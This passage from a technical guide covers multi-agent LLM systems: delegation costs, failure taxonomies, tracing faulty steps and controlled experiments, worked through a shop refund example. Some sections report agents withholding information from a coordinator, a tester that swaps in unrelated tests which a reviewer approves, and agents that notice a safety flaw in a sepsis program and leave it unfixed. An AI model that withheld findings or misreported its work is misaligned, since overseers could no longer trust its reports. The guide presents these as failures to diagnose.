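$\text{Sav}_k$ is the share of the cost that delegation saves, $\text{Risk}_k$ combines the average and the worst loss of quality, and $\delta$ sets how much savings matter. The system delegates when $D_k$ is at least 0.15, keeps the work when $D_k$ is −0.15 or lower, and otherwise leaves the decision to the lead model during the task. With equal weights throughout, a saving of 60%, an average loss of 0.04 and a worst loss of 0.30 give a $D_k$ of about 0.22, so the system delegates. If the worst loss were 0.90, $D_k$ would be about 0.07, and the lead model would decide.

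*Delegent* measured such savings with a small model as the subagent. On tasks that needed fewer than 25 model calls, delegation cut the large model's cost to about 60% of what it was when working alone, but 11% of these tasks became more expensive. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter, and no task became more expensive.

Written rules for delegation can lead to different decisions in the same case. The prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, permits delegation when a subtask needs several steps and produces a result that can be checked independently. The refund qualifies, since the subagent looks up the payment and then issues the refund. A prompt in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells the agent not to delegate urgent work that its next step depends on. The coordinator's reply depends on the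 refund, so this rule favors having the coordinator handle the case itself. A framework with such a rule could discourage a delegation that the shop needs.

### When subagents beat a single agent

If delegation is rarely worthwhile for a certain kind of work, removing the subagent may be the better fix. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) says that single agents handle most business workflows effectively. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) reports that in comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than a design with subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents in its customer-facing agent, which made replies slower and their style inconsistent.

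Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- A single agent performs measurably worse because its context has grown too large.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose among its tools, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

The shop's coordinator may fit the last of these, though the shop could also fix the conflicting lines. Separate permissions are another reason to keep the refund subagent, because they prevent the agent that talks to customers from issuing refunds. Replacing the subagent with a skill would remove the need to delegate, but the coordinator might not open the skill, since agents don't do so reliably.

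In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues ran three coding agents on 354 tasks with subagents enabled and disabled, keeping the model, prompt and time limit the same. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one issue, and on LoopsBench, where each task involves a long series of dependent changes.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench, alone | SWE-bench, subagents | LoopsBench, alone | LoopsBench, subagents |
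|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On the short tasks, subagents helped none of the agents and made two of them considerably worse. On the long tasks, they helped two agents, but the sample included only 28 LoopsBench tasks, so Claude Code's gain was four more tasks solved. The share of tests passed depends less on any single task, and on LoopsBench it rose for all three agents.

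Enabling subagents multiplied the three agents' token use by 1.41 to 3.31 and increased the average running time of each. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer with subagents. Codex solved slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues enabled Claude Code's Dynamic Workflow, which writes a script for groups of subagents, so Claude Code's worse results may not apply to an agent that starts one specialist.

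Forcing an agent to delegate can hurt its results, even on long tasks. After neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used subagents voluntarily, Zhou and colleagues required at least five delegated tasks. Earnings per GPU-hour rose from $7.31 to $10.32 for Opus 5.5's server but fell from $9.70 to $2.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol's. Both runs with forced delegation cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as working alone.

GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt the server's core when it worked alone, but with 18 subagents it kept all the GPU work for itself and gave them small patches. Opus 5.5 gave some of its six subagents their own GPUs so they could test their work. There was only one run per setup, and Opus 5.5 earned more alone at medium effort ($11.07) than with subagents at high effort, so the income figures are weak evidence that subagents helped it. However, the logs show how dividing the work badly could have held GPT-6.1 Sol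 back.

The shop can estimate $p_{\text{sub}}$ and $p_{\text{alone}}$ by running its own cases in two setups against a test copy of the payment system. In one setup the developer removes the Agent tool, and in the other, code starts the refund subagent on every case. The developer should count a case as a success if the customer ended up with the right amount of money, because counting delegations would mean assuming that delegating is better. Sixty cases are plenty to detect a difference as large as 10% against 92%. Reliably detecting a difference between 95% and 97% would take about 1,500 cases in each setup, and the coordinator's choice to answer alone would rarely be worth correcting for so small a gain.

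## Tracing failures that arise between agents

Even when the coordinator delegates and every call works, the customer may not get her money back. Suppose the log for the double charge looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Starts the refund subagent with the brief "Check the payment for order 5518." |
| 2 | Refund subagent | Looks up the order and finds two charges of €40 |
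| 3 | Refund subagent | Reports "Payment for order 5518 is complete." |
| 4 | Coordinator | Tells the customer that her payment went through, and closes the case |

None of the earlier tests would find a fault here, because the subagent started, ran and returned a result, and the call counts toward call recall. The failure is in the messages between the agents. The coordinator left the complaint out of its brief, and the subagent left the second charge out of its report. The coordinator then accepted the report, although it didn't answer the customer.

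### Briefs, reports and overlapping roles

*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a problem Anthropic had with vague briefs. The system's lead agent, which divides a question among subagents, at first wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had interpreted its brief reasonably, so the duplication showed up only when someone compared the three subagents' work.

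Anthropic now recommends that every brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. For the double charge, the coordinator could write:

> A customer says we charged her twice for order 5518. Check the payment ledger for two charges. If you find them, refund the later one. Don't contact the customer. Report both transaction numbers, the amount you refunded and anything you couldn't do.

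The first sentence matters most, because an ordinary subagent receives nothing else from the conversation. The last clause covers a subagent that can look up payments but lacks permission to refund them. Without that clause, the subagent might report only the lookup, and the coordinator might assume the refund had gone through.

Overlapping roles cause a different problem, duplicated work. If the shop has a refund subagent and a billing-support subagent and both receive the complaint, each may refund the same charge, and each refund will look correct in that agent's log. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name. In another, over half the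 agents chose to build either a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler, even though they could talk to each other and were free to build anything impressive.

A subagent's report can lose information as easily as the brief it receives. Anthropic describes an order-lookup subagent that returns only a short summary to the main agent. This saves space in the main agent's context, but the main agent can't use any detail the summary leaves out. A developer should therefore compare each subagent's report with the results of its tool calls. In the shop's log, that comparison would show that the subagent had found two charges and mentioned neither.

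An agent may also receive good information and ignore it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a team of agents building a file-transfer program. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Someone reading only that last exchange would have seen a tester submit working tests and a reviewer approve them.

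### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

The best-known catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The team developed it at Berkeley by closely reading 150 logs, and it sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks, labelled with these modes. System design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and faulty checking of the result for 23.5%. The table shows the modes closest to the shop's problem.

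| Failure mode | Share of labels | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts reasoning | 13.2% | The coordinator reasons that the refund subagent should take the case, then answers the customer itself. |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The coordinator treats "payment is complete" as confirmation that the case is resolved. |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The refund subagent starts investigating a late delivery. |
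| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The refund subagent receives no order number and guesses. |
| Ignored input from another agent | 1.9% | The report mentions two charges and the coordinator overlooks them. |
| Withheld information | 0.8% | The subagent finds two charges and doesn't report them. |

These percentages are shares of all the labels, so they don't give the chance that a run contains a particular failure. Withheld information may also be undercounted at 0.8%, because a reader can spot it only by knowing what the silent agent knew. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent operating a phone app knew that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing until the supervisor gave up. A reader could reasonably label this as either agent's failure.

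The most useful failure mode for diagnosing omitted calls is the one in which an agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning. If the coordinator's reasoning names the refund subagent but no call is recorded, the coordinator probably recognised the need to delegate, and rewriting the subagent's description is unlikely to help. But the developer has to check the raw output first, because the parser may have lost the call.

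Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88) after several rounds of discussing disagreements and refining the definitions. However, a language model labelled most of the 1,600 logs, and its agreement with the humans was lower (κ = 0.77). *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about the exact failure even when given identical inputs and definitions, so a single judge's label is best treated as a lead to follow up.

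MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's logs came from teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Failure modes such as losing the conversation history don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. For example, the shop's refund subagent never had the customer's conversation, so it can't lose it. If the shop passed refunds to a payment company's agent, the taxonomy would fit even less well, because neither side could read the other's log.

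### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone wouldn't remove these failures and that developers would have to organise their agents better. To support this, they kept the model fixed and changed the organisation of two systems. ChatDev, a simulated software company, originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. Prompts that made agents keep to their roles and respect the hierarchy raised this to 11. A new structure, in which work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with every review, raised it to 13. On math problems in a second framework, AG2, better prompts added about five percentage points, while a new structure clearly helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4.

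The ChatDev gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the system still failed most of its tasks after both changes. The experiments show that organisation can matter for a given model, but not what a better model would do. Cemri and colleagues describe their claim about better models as a conjecture. Most of their evidence comes from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

Newer models have solved some of the problem. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a game together. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes that conflicted with one another, and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes and also worked on shared files. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference, contrary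 to what the conjecture would predict. All the games were bad, even those from the groups that coordinated better.

Anthropic also tested whether agents share what they know, which is closer to the shop's problem. Each group of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so a better model greatly reduced the failure but didn't remove it. The shop can remove it more easily by requiring the refund subagent to report every charge it finds.

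Verification also remains a weak point. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by more recent models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. The conjecture therefore holds only in part. A better model can fix a particular coordination failure without any change in organisation, but a developer can't assume it will fix the one they are facing.

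### Errors that groups fail to correct

Some teams of agents debate a question instead of dividing up a task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates among open models that ended with a wrong answer, and found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of them. That number is less informative than it looks, because a group that had recovered would usually have reached the right answer and been left out of the sample.

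Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. They found at least one error in 91.2% of those debates too. The table shows how often several types of error appeared in each group.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation of the question | 8% | 60% |

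A developer who read only the failed debates would find many reasoning errors and might try to fix them, even though the successful debates contained just as many. Similarly, before blaming vague briefs for the shop's lost refunds, the developer should check how often the coordinator wrote an equally vague brief and the customer still got her refund.

Pitre and colleagues also compared different setups on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Across all the datasets, when only a minority of agents began with the correct answer, they failed to change the group's answer more than twice as often as they succeeded. The agents in these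 debates all worked on the same question, so the rates may not carry over to a coordinator that gives its subagents separate tasks. The results of both this study and MAST suggest checking how a system handles mistakes, as well as trying to prevent them.

### Work that each agent leaves to another

In the shop's log, either agent could have confirmed that the customer had received her money. Perhaps the coordinator assumed the refund subagent would do it, while the subagent kept to its brief. Social psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* when people in a group do less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models.

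In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each run had to sacrifice one goal to some extent. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They then tried several changes to the team, including these two:

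- **Group chat.** The manager posted a summary of who was doing what, and all nine agents could ask questions and raise problems.
- **Safety lead.** The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety lead and written safety document | Single agent |
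|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +79 | +84 | +60 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +23 | +29 | +36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +38 | +36 | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +16 | +19 | +1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +5 |

To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data ($T$), saw that the program was missing sepsis cases ($D$), and tried to fix the problem ($F$). Claude also recorded whether agents that saw the problem left it to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing. Agents that saw the problem but didn't try to fix it, leave it to someone else, or argue against fixing it counted as ignoring it. Claude had to support each positive answer with a quotation.

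The researchers then estimated the safety score with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \text{team setup} + \text{model} + aT + bD + cF + \text{error}$$

In the regression without $T$, $D$ and $F$, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the original team on average. Including them shrank the gap to 3.9 points, so the three behaviors account for $(24.1 - 3.9)/24.1 \approx 84\%$ of the difference. Most of the single agent's advantage came in runs where an agent tested the whole program and tried to fix the problems it found.

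This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the lower scores. The researchers randomly assigned the team setups but not the agents' behavior, so something else may have affected both the behavior and the score. The judge also received each run's final score before reading the transcripts, which could have influenced its answers despite the quotations.

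The safety lead probably helped more than the group chat because the chat let agents report problems but didn't assign anyone to look for them. Coders who had tested only their own modules had little to report. When the chat did help, as with Mythos Preview, it seems to have worked the same way as the lead. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 74% of the chat's average gain and 76% of the lead's.

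Permission to act wasn't enough by itself. In another version, the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem they saw. Neither this nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The written safety document raised scores but barely changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have made them more cautious about their own modules instead.

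The results were weaker on a second task, a program that recommends news articles and is supposed to avoid misinformation. The three behaviors explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could have been chance. On average, the safety lead alone improved the score by 1.5 points and the group chat by 4.3, the reverse of their order on the first task. The lead and the document together added 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. A named lead is therefore worth trying, preferably with a written statement of the goal, but it may not fix the problem.

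Srinivasan and colleagues also found that the gap between teams and single agents didn't shrink steadily as models became more capable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. Testing the shop's coordinator alone would be a poor way to predict how it behaves with subagents.

The shop could make the coordinator responsible for the result of each refund case, with an instruction such as "Before you close a billing case, check the payment ledger to confirm that the refund has gone through." To do this, the coordinator would need read access to the ledger, but it still wouldn't need permission to issue refunds.

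### Finding the responsible agent and step

The shop's log has four steps, but a long task can have hundreds, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask it to identify them. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in half and decide which half contains the error.

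Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested these approaches in 2025 on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs with human labels. The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step responsible only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because there are far fewer agents than steps.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, improved on this by summarising the agents' behavior before judging it. Their system, AgentScope, writes a short record of each step's purpose, reasoning and action, and any sign that information was missing. It then checks the records for particular faults. One check compares the purpose stated in one step with the action in the next, so it should catch a coordinator that decides to delegate but then replies itself. Finally, AgentScope selects the fault that best explains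 the bad outcome.

AgentScope correctly located the step in 25.4% to 77.8% of runs from automatically generated agent systems, and in 22.4% to 34.5% of runs from systems designed by people. The 2025 figure of 14.2% is therefore out of date. Part of the improvement may come from newer models, but asking a new model directly is not enough. GPT-5.1, the best plain judge on Bi and colleagues' failure data, scored 18.15%. The shop's system was designed by people, and for such systems even AgentScope's best result is only about 20 correct answers in 58 runs.

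*Replay* tests a suspected step instead of judging it from the log. The developer corrects one action, lets the agents continue from there, and checks whether the task now succeeds. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau'_{i,t}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. The decisive error is then the earliest step for which

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau'_{i,t}) = 0$$

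Replay is slow, so AgenTracer, another system from 2025, uses it to prepare training data. According to Liu and colleagues, AgenTracer labels runs by replaying them and by inserting faults, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model to find the responsible step from the log alone.

A developer who replays a refund case by hand should use a test copy of the payment system, since a replay on the live system may issue a real refund. They should also rerun the case several times without any correction. If 40% of those runs succeed, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure. The correction mustn't do another agent's work. If the corrected brief says "there are two charges, refund the second", the run would succeed even if the subagent couldn't find the second charge itself.

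Replay helps least when each agent leaves work to another. If no agent tested the sepsis program, there is no faulty test to correct, and adding a test to any of nine agents' work might make the run succeed. The method would still identify a single agent and step, but the choice would depend mostly on the rule of picking the earliest one.

MAScope, a system by Liu and colleagues, works out from the log which agents pass information to which, and uses this communication structure to classify the type of failure. It does not identify the agent or step responsible. Information tended to get lost in chains, where each agent passes work to the next, while the typical problem in teams with a central coordinator, such as the shop's, was faulty checking.

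Liu and colleagues scored MAScope by comparing its answers with the labels in 851 MAST logs, using the average $F_1$ across the 14 failure modes. Supplying the true structure raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350, and using a structure inferred from the log raised it to 0.346. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 from the log alone and 0.399 with the structure. The small model also received a list of how often each failure occurs in that type of team, so some of its gain may come from those frequencies rather than from better analysis of the log. MAScope is most useful for sorting many logs cheaply. For 1,000 runs of the same system, Liu and colleagues estimate that it would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4.

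| Method | What it identifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (2025) | Agent | 53.5% correct |
| Model judge (2025) | Step | 14.2% correct, now out of date |
| AgentScope, from Bi and colleagues | Step | 25.4–77.8% correct in generated systems, 22.4–34.5% in human-designed ones |
| MAScope, from Liu and colleagues | Type of failure | Average $F_1$ of 0.346 with a small model |

### Why the step is not the cause

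Suppose the developer replays the shop's four-step log. With a better brief at step 1, the subagent refunds the second charge. Correcting step 3 also works, because a coordinator that reads about two charges asks for a refund. So does correcting step 4, where the coordinator could have noticed that the report didn't address the complaint. The rule selects step 1 because it is the earliest of the three. Bi and colleagues object to labeling the first possible mistake, because a capable agent often repairs an early error. They look instead for the fault with the greatest effect on the outcome. By that standard, the developer might reasonably choose step 3.

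Even if everyone agrees on step 1, the developer still doesn't know why the coordinator wrote such a short brief. Several causes could produce the same six words:

| Possible cause | Where the developer would find it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent's description says only "checks payments" | Tool definition in the coordinator's input | Describe refunds and list what a brief must include |
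| The system prompt says "keep every message brief" | Coordinator's instructions | Limit the rule to messages for customers |
| The framework cut off the rest of the brief | Coordinator's raw output compared with the subagent's input | Repair the software |
| The model tends to write short briefs | Briefs from another model with the same input | Give the coordinator a template for briefs |

Replay can't distinguish these causes, because it replaces the coordinator's brief. A good brief leads to a refund whether the original was short because of the description, the prompt, the framework or the model. To find the cause, the developer has to change one of these and let the coordinator write the brief again.

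## Separating configuration faults from model limits by experiment

Each of the earlier tests examines one possible cause. If a developer runs them on different conversations in different weeks, the call rate may change because the conversations changed, or by chance. Combining the tests into one experiment is more reliable. The developer chooses a fixed set of tasks, measures the failing system's call rate on them, and then changes one thing at a time.

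### Choosing the tasks

Suppose the shop collects 200 past conversations in which the coordinator should start the refund subagent and 200 in which it shouldn't. (All the shop's figures in this section are illustrative.) It could start with fewer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is enough to detect a large effect.

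The conversations that don't need the subagent should resemble the ones that do. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a question first and saying that its tools can't help. For the conversations that don't need the subagent, the shop could use a customer who reports a double charge without saying which order, and one who wants a refund for something they bought elsewhere.

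A system that always delegates looks perfect if the test includes no cases where delegating is the wrong choice. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, each with a specialist model that the agent could run. In three tasks, the specialist was better than the agent's own model. In the fourth, a set of astronomy questions, the agent's own model scored 97% alone and the specialist scored 67%. Agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and their average score was about 69%.

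Two employees can label the conversations, as in the test for ambiguous instructions, and the shop should rewrite or drop any they disagree on. The developer should also have ordinary code start the refund subagent in all 200 refund cases and check that each customer gets the right amount. In any case where this fails, a better decision by the coordinator wouldn't have helped. Faults in a test are easily mistaken for faults in the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing research results. After Anthropic fixed errors in the tasks and the grading and used a less restrictive framework, the same model scored 95%.

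Every run needs a fresh copy of the payment system. Otherwise the first run refunds the extra charge, the next run finds nothing to refund, and a coordinator that correctly answers the customer without delegating counts as a failure.

### Changing one thing at a time

Before changing anything, the developer records the whole setup. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, lists six factors to record, including the exact version of the model, the framework, the tools and the provider. The provider matters because two services can offer a model under the same name but use different system instructions or sample tokens differently.

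The developer then runs the unchanged setup twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test, comparing a model with itself to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the shop's coordinator makes 124 of the 200 expected calls in one run and 130 in the next, a change to the setup that adds six calls is no evidence of an improvement.

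A small change is easier to interpret than a large one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* kept the programming task, the tool and the surrounding prompt the same and replaced only the verb in the request. Qwen3-8B often called the tool when asked to "write" a function, but could reply in text when asked to "discuss" it. Rewriting the whole request would not have shown whether the verb caused the difference.

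The developer makes each change in the table below separately and counts attempted calls in the raw output. This leaves every decision to the coordinator, unlike replaying a run with one action corrected.

| Change | What it supports if the calls appear | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Name the refund subagent in the request | The subagent is available, and the model can start it when asked. | The description, the instructions or the model's default tendency may still be the cause. |
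| Force the call | The model and the server can produce a valid call. | Would the model choose to make it? |
| Send the same requests to a reference service | The original provider's software or settings were suppressing the calls. | Is it the template, the decoding settings or the precision? |
| Reduce the prompt to one clear instruction | Something in the deleted text was preventing the calls. | Was it one line, several together or too many? |
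| Rewrite the subagent's description | The old wording was part of the cause. | Would another model have coped with it? |
| Use another model | The two models respond differently to this setup. | The setup may still be faulty, because the other model may tolerate the fault. |
| None of these brings the calls back | A limit in the model becomes the best remaining explanation. | There may be two faults at once, or a prompt that nobody has tried. |

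The developer should check the software before the wording, because a faulty chat template can make any prompt look bad. A comparison with a reference service exposed the missing calls from Kimi K2. If a change reveals a software fault, the developer should repair it and keep the repair for later tests. The developer should make every other change separately to the original prompt and description, so that the effects don't mix.

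Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that occur in pairs. When Wang and Sang served Qwen2.5-Coder with the wrong template and the wrong parser, replacing either one alone recovered no calls. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that if two components help only in combination, no test of a single component will show it. Testing every combination of four on-off factors takes 16 setups, but the researchers used a standard design with 8 that still separates the effect of each factor from the effects of pairs. The shop can start with single changes, but if none restores the calls, it should try the most likely pair together before blaming the model.

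### Measuring the effect of a new description

Suppose naming the refund subagent works, the reference service gives the same results as the shop's provider, and a shorter prompt changes little. The developer then rewrites the subagent's description, and attempted calls rise from 124 of the 200 refund cases to 178, which raises recall from 62% to 89%.

Another 200 conversations would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this uncertainty for tests of language models. The standard error of the difference is

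$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

and the 95% interval is $0.27 \pm 1.96 \times 0.041$, or about 19 to 35 points. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as if they came from different conversations. They came from the same ones, so the developer can compare each conversation with itself:

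| | Call with new description | No call with new description |
|---|---|---|
| Call with old description | 118 | 6 |
| No call with old description | 60 | 16 |

Only the 66 conversations whose result changed affect the difference. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(60 + 6)/200 - 0.27^2}{200}} \approx 0.036$$

which narrows the interval to about 20 to 34 points. The gain in precision costs nothing, because the same conversations tend to be hard under both descriptions. The table also tells the developer what to read next: the 6 conversations that got worse, and the 16 that failed both times.

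### Repeated runs and sample size

A conversation can move from one column to the other by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task whose score appeared to rise by 0.300 under a new configuration. On repeated runs, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of 432 configurations five times on each task, and 42% of the configuration-task combinations finished in some runs but not in others.

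Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With identical settings, an agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs, and the variation was no smaller at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature can also change what the developer is measuring. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller likewise advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends running each task several times instead.

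The developer should first average the repeated runs for each conversation. Running 200 conversations five times each gives 200 averages, which carry less information than 1,000 separate conversations. Near-copies cause a similar problem. If the shop had written 40 complaints and rephrased each one five times, its 200 conversations would be closer to 40 independent cases. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions in real benchmarks made the standard error up to three times as large. A threefold increase here would widen the unpaired interval from 19–35 points to about 3–51.

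How many conversations the shop needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, using separate conversations for each description and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

conversations per description. A rise from 62% to 89% needs about 36, which fits Anthropic's advice to start small. A rise from 91% to 94% needs about 1,200. More runs per conversation help too, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, ten answers to each instead of one reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

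With too few runs, the developer may choose the worse option. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the same machine-learning task. When they compared three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The differences between their agents were small, so telling them apart reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each. The shop needs far fewer runs to detect a 27-point difference.

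### When the model and the description both matter

The new description worked, so the shop could conclude that it had a configuration fault. But suppose the developer also tests a second, stronger model with both descriptions, on the same 200 refund cases:

| | Old description | New description | Gain from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 62% | 89% | 27 points |
| Second model | 91% | 94% | 3 points |
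| Gain from the model | 29 points | 5 points | |

A developer who kept the old description and tried the second model would have seen recall rise by 29 points, and could have concluded just as reasonably that the first model was the problem. Both comparisons are sound, but the two gains can't be added together. Adding them to the starting 62% would give $62 + 27 + 29 = 118\%$, while making both changes gives 94%.

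The gains overlap because most of the missing calls needed both a vague description and a model that couldn't cope with one. An *interaction* measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of tool-using workflows, calculates it as a difference between differences:

$$(89 - 62) - (94 - 91) = 24 \text{ points}$$

If the four results come from independent runs, the 95% interval for this interaction is about 14 to 34 points, so the description's effect differs between the models. The 3-point gain for the second model has an interval of roughly −2 to 8, so the new description may not help that model.

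Part of the interaction arises because the second model's recall was already 91%, which left it little room to improve. Comparing the share of missing calls that the description recovered accounts for this. That share was 71% for the first model (54 of 76) and 33% for the second (6 of 18), so the effect is still smaller for the second model, though 18 missing calls are too few for a precise estimate.

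The missing calls therefore can't be blamed on the model or the configuration alone. The old description is faulty, but only the weaker model fails because of it. The shop can still choose a fix, because rewriting the description is nearly free and gets the first model to 89%, while a new model costs more and would leave the faulty description in place. If the shop later moved its coordinator to a cheaper model, the missing calls could return, and nobody might remember why.

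Interactions can also reverse an effect. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents more time, those running the small and medium Qwen3.5 models finished more often but got lower scores, while those running the large model improved on both. A developer who tested extra time on only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others. More information about the task helped the Qwen models most, while more time helped Claude Sonnet 5 most. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that upgrading the model helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped two others.

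A newer model can even fail with a tool definition that worked for an older one. *Better Models* describes this problem in Pi, a coding agent whose editing tool takes a list of replacements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to otherwise correct calls, and Pi rejected them. Older Claude models didn't add these fields. *Better Models* suggests that the newer models may have learned the habit in Claude Code, whose editing tool has a simpler format and silently ignores unexpected fields, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that explanation.

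A minimal test can miss a fault. In the same case, a fresh request to edit a file never reproduced the failure, but when the developer continued one user's real session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved that rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures. If the shop's coordinator passes every short test, its developer should repeat the tests from a copy of a real conversation that failed.

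### What success and failure show about ability

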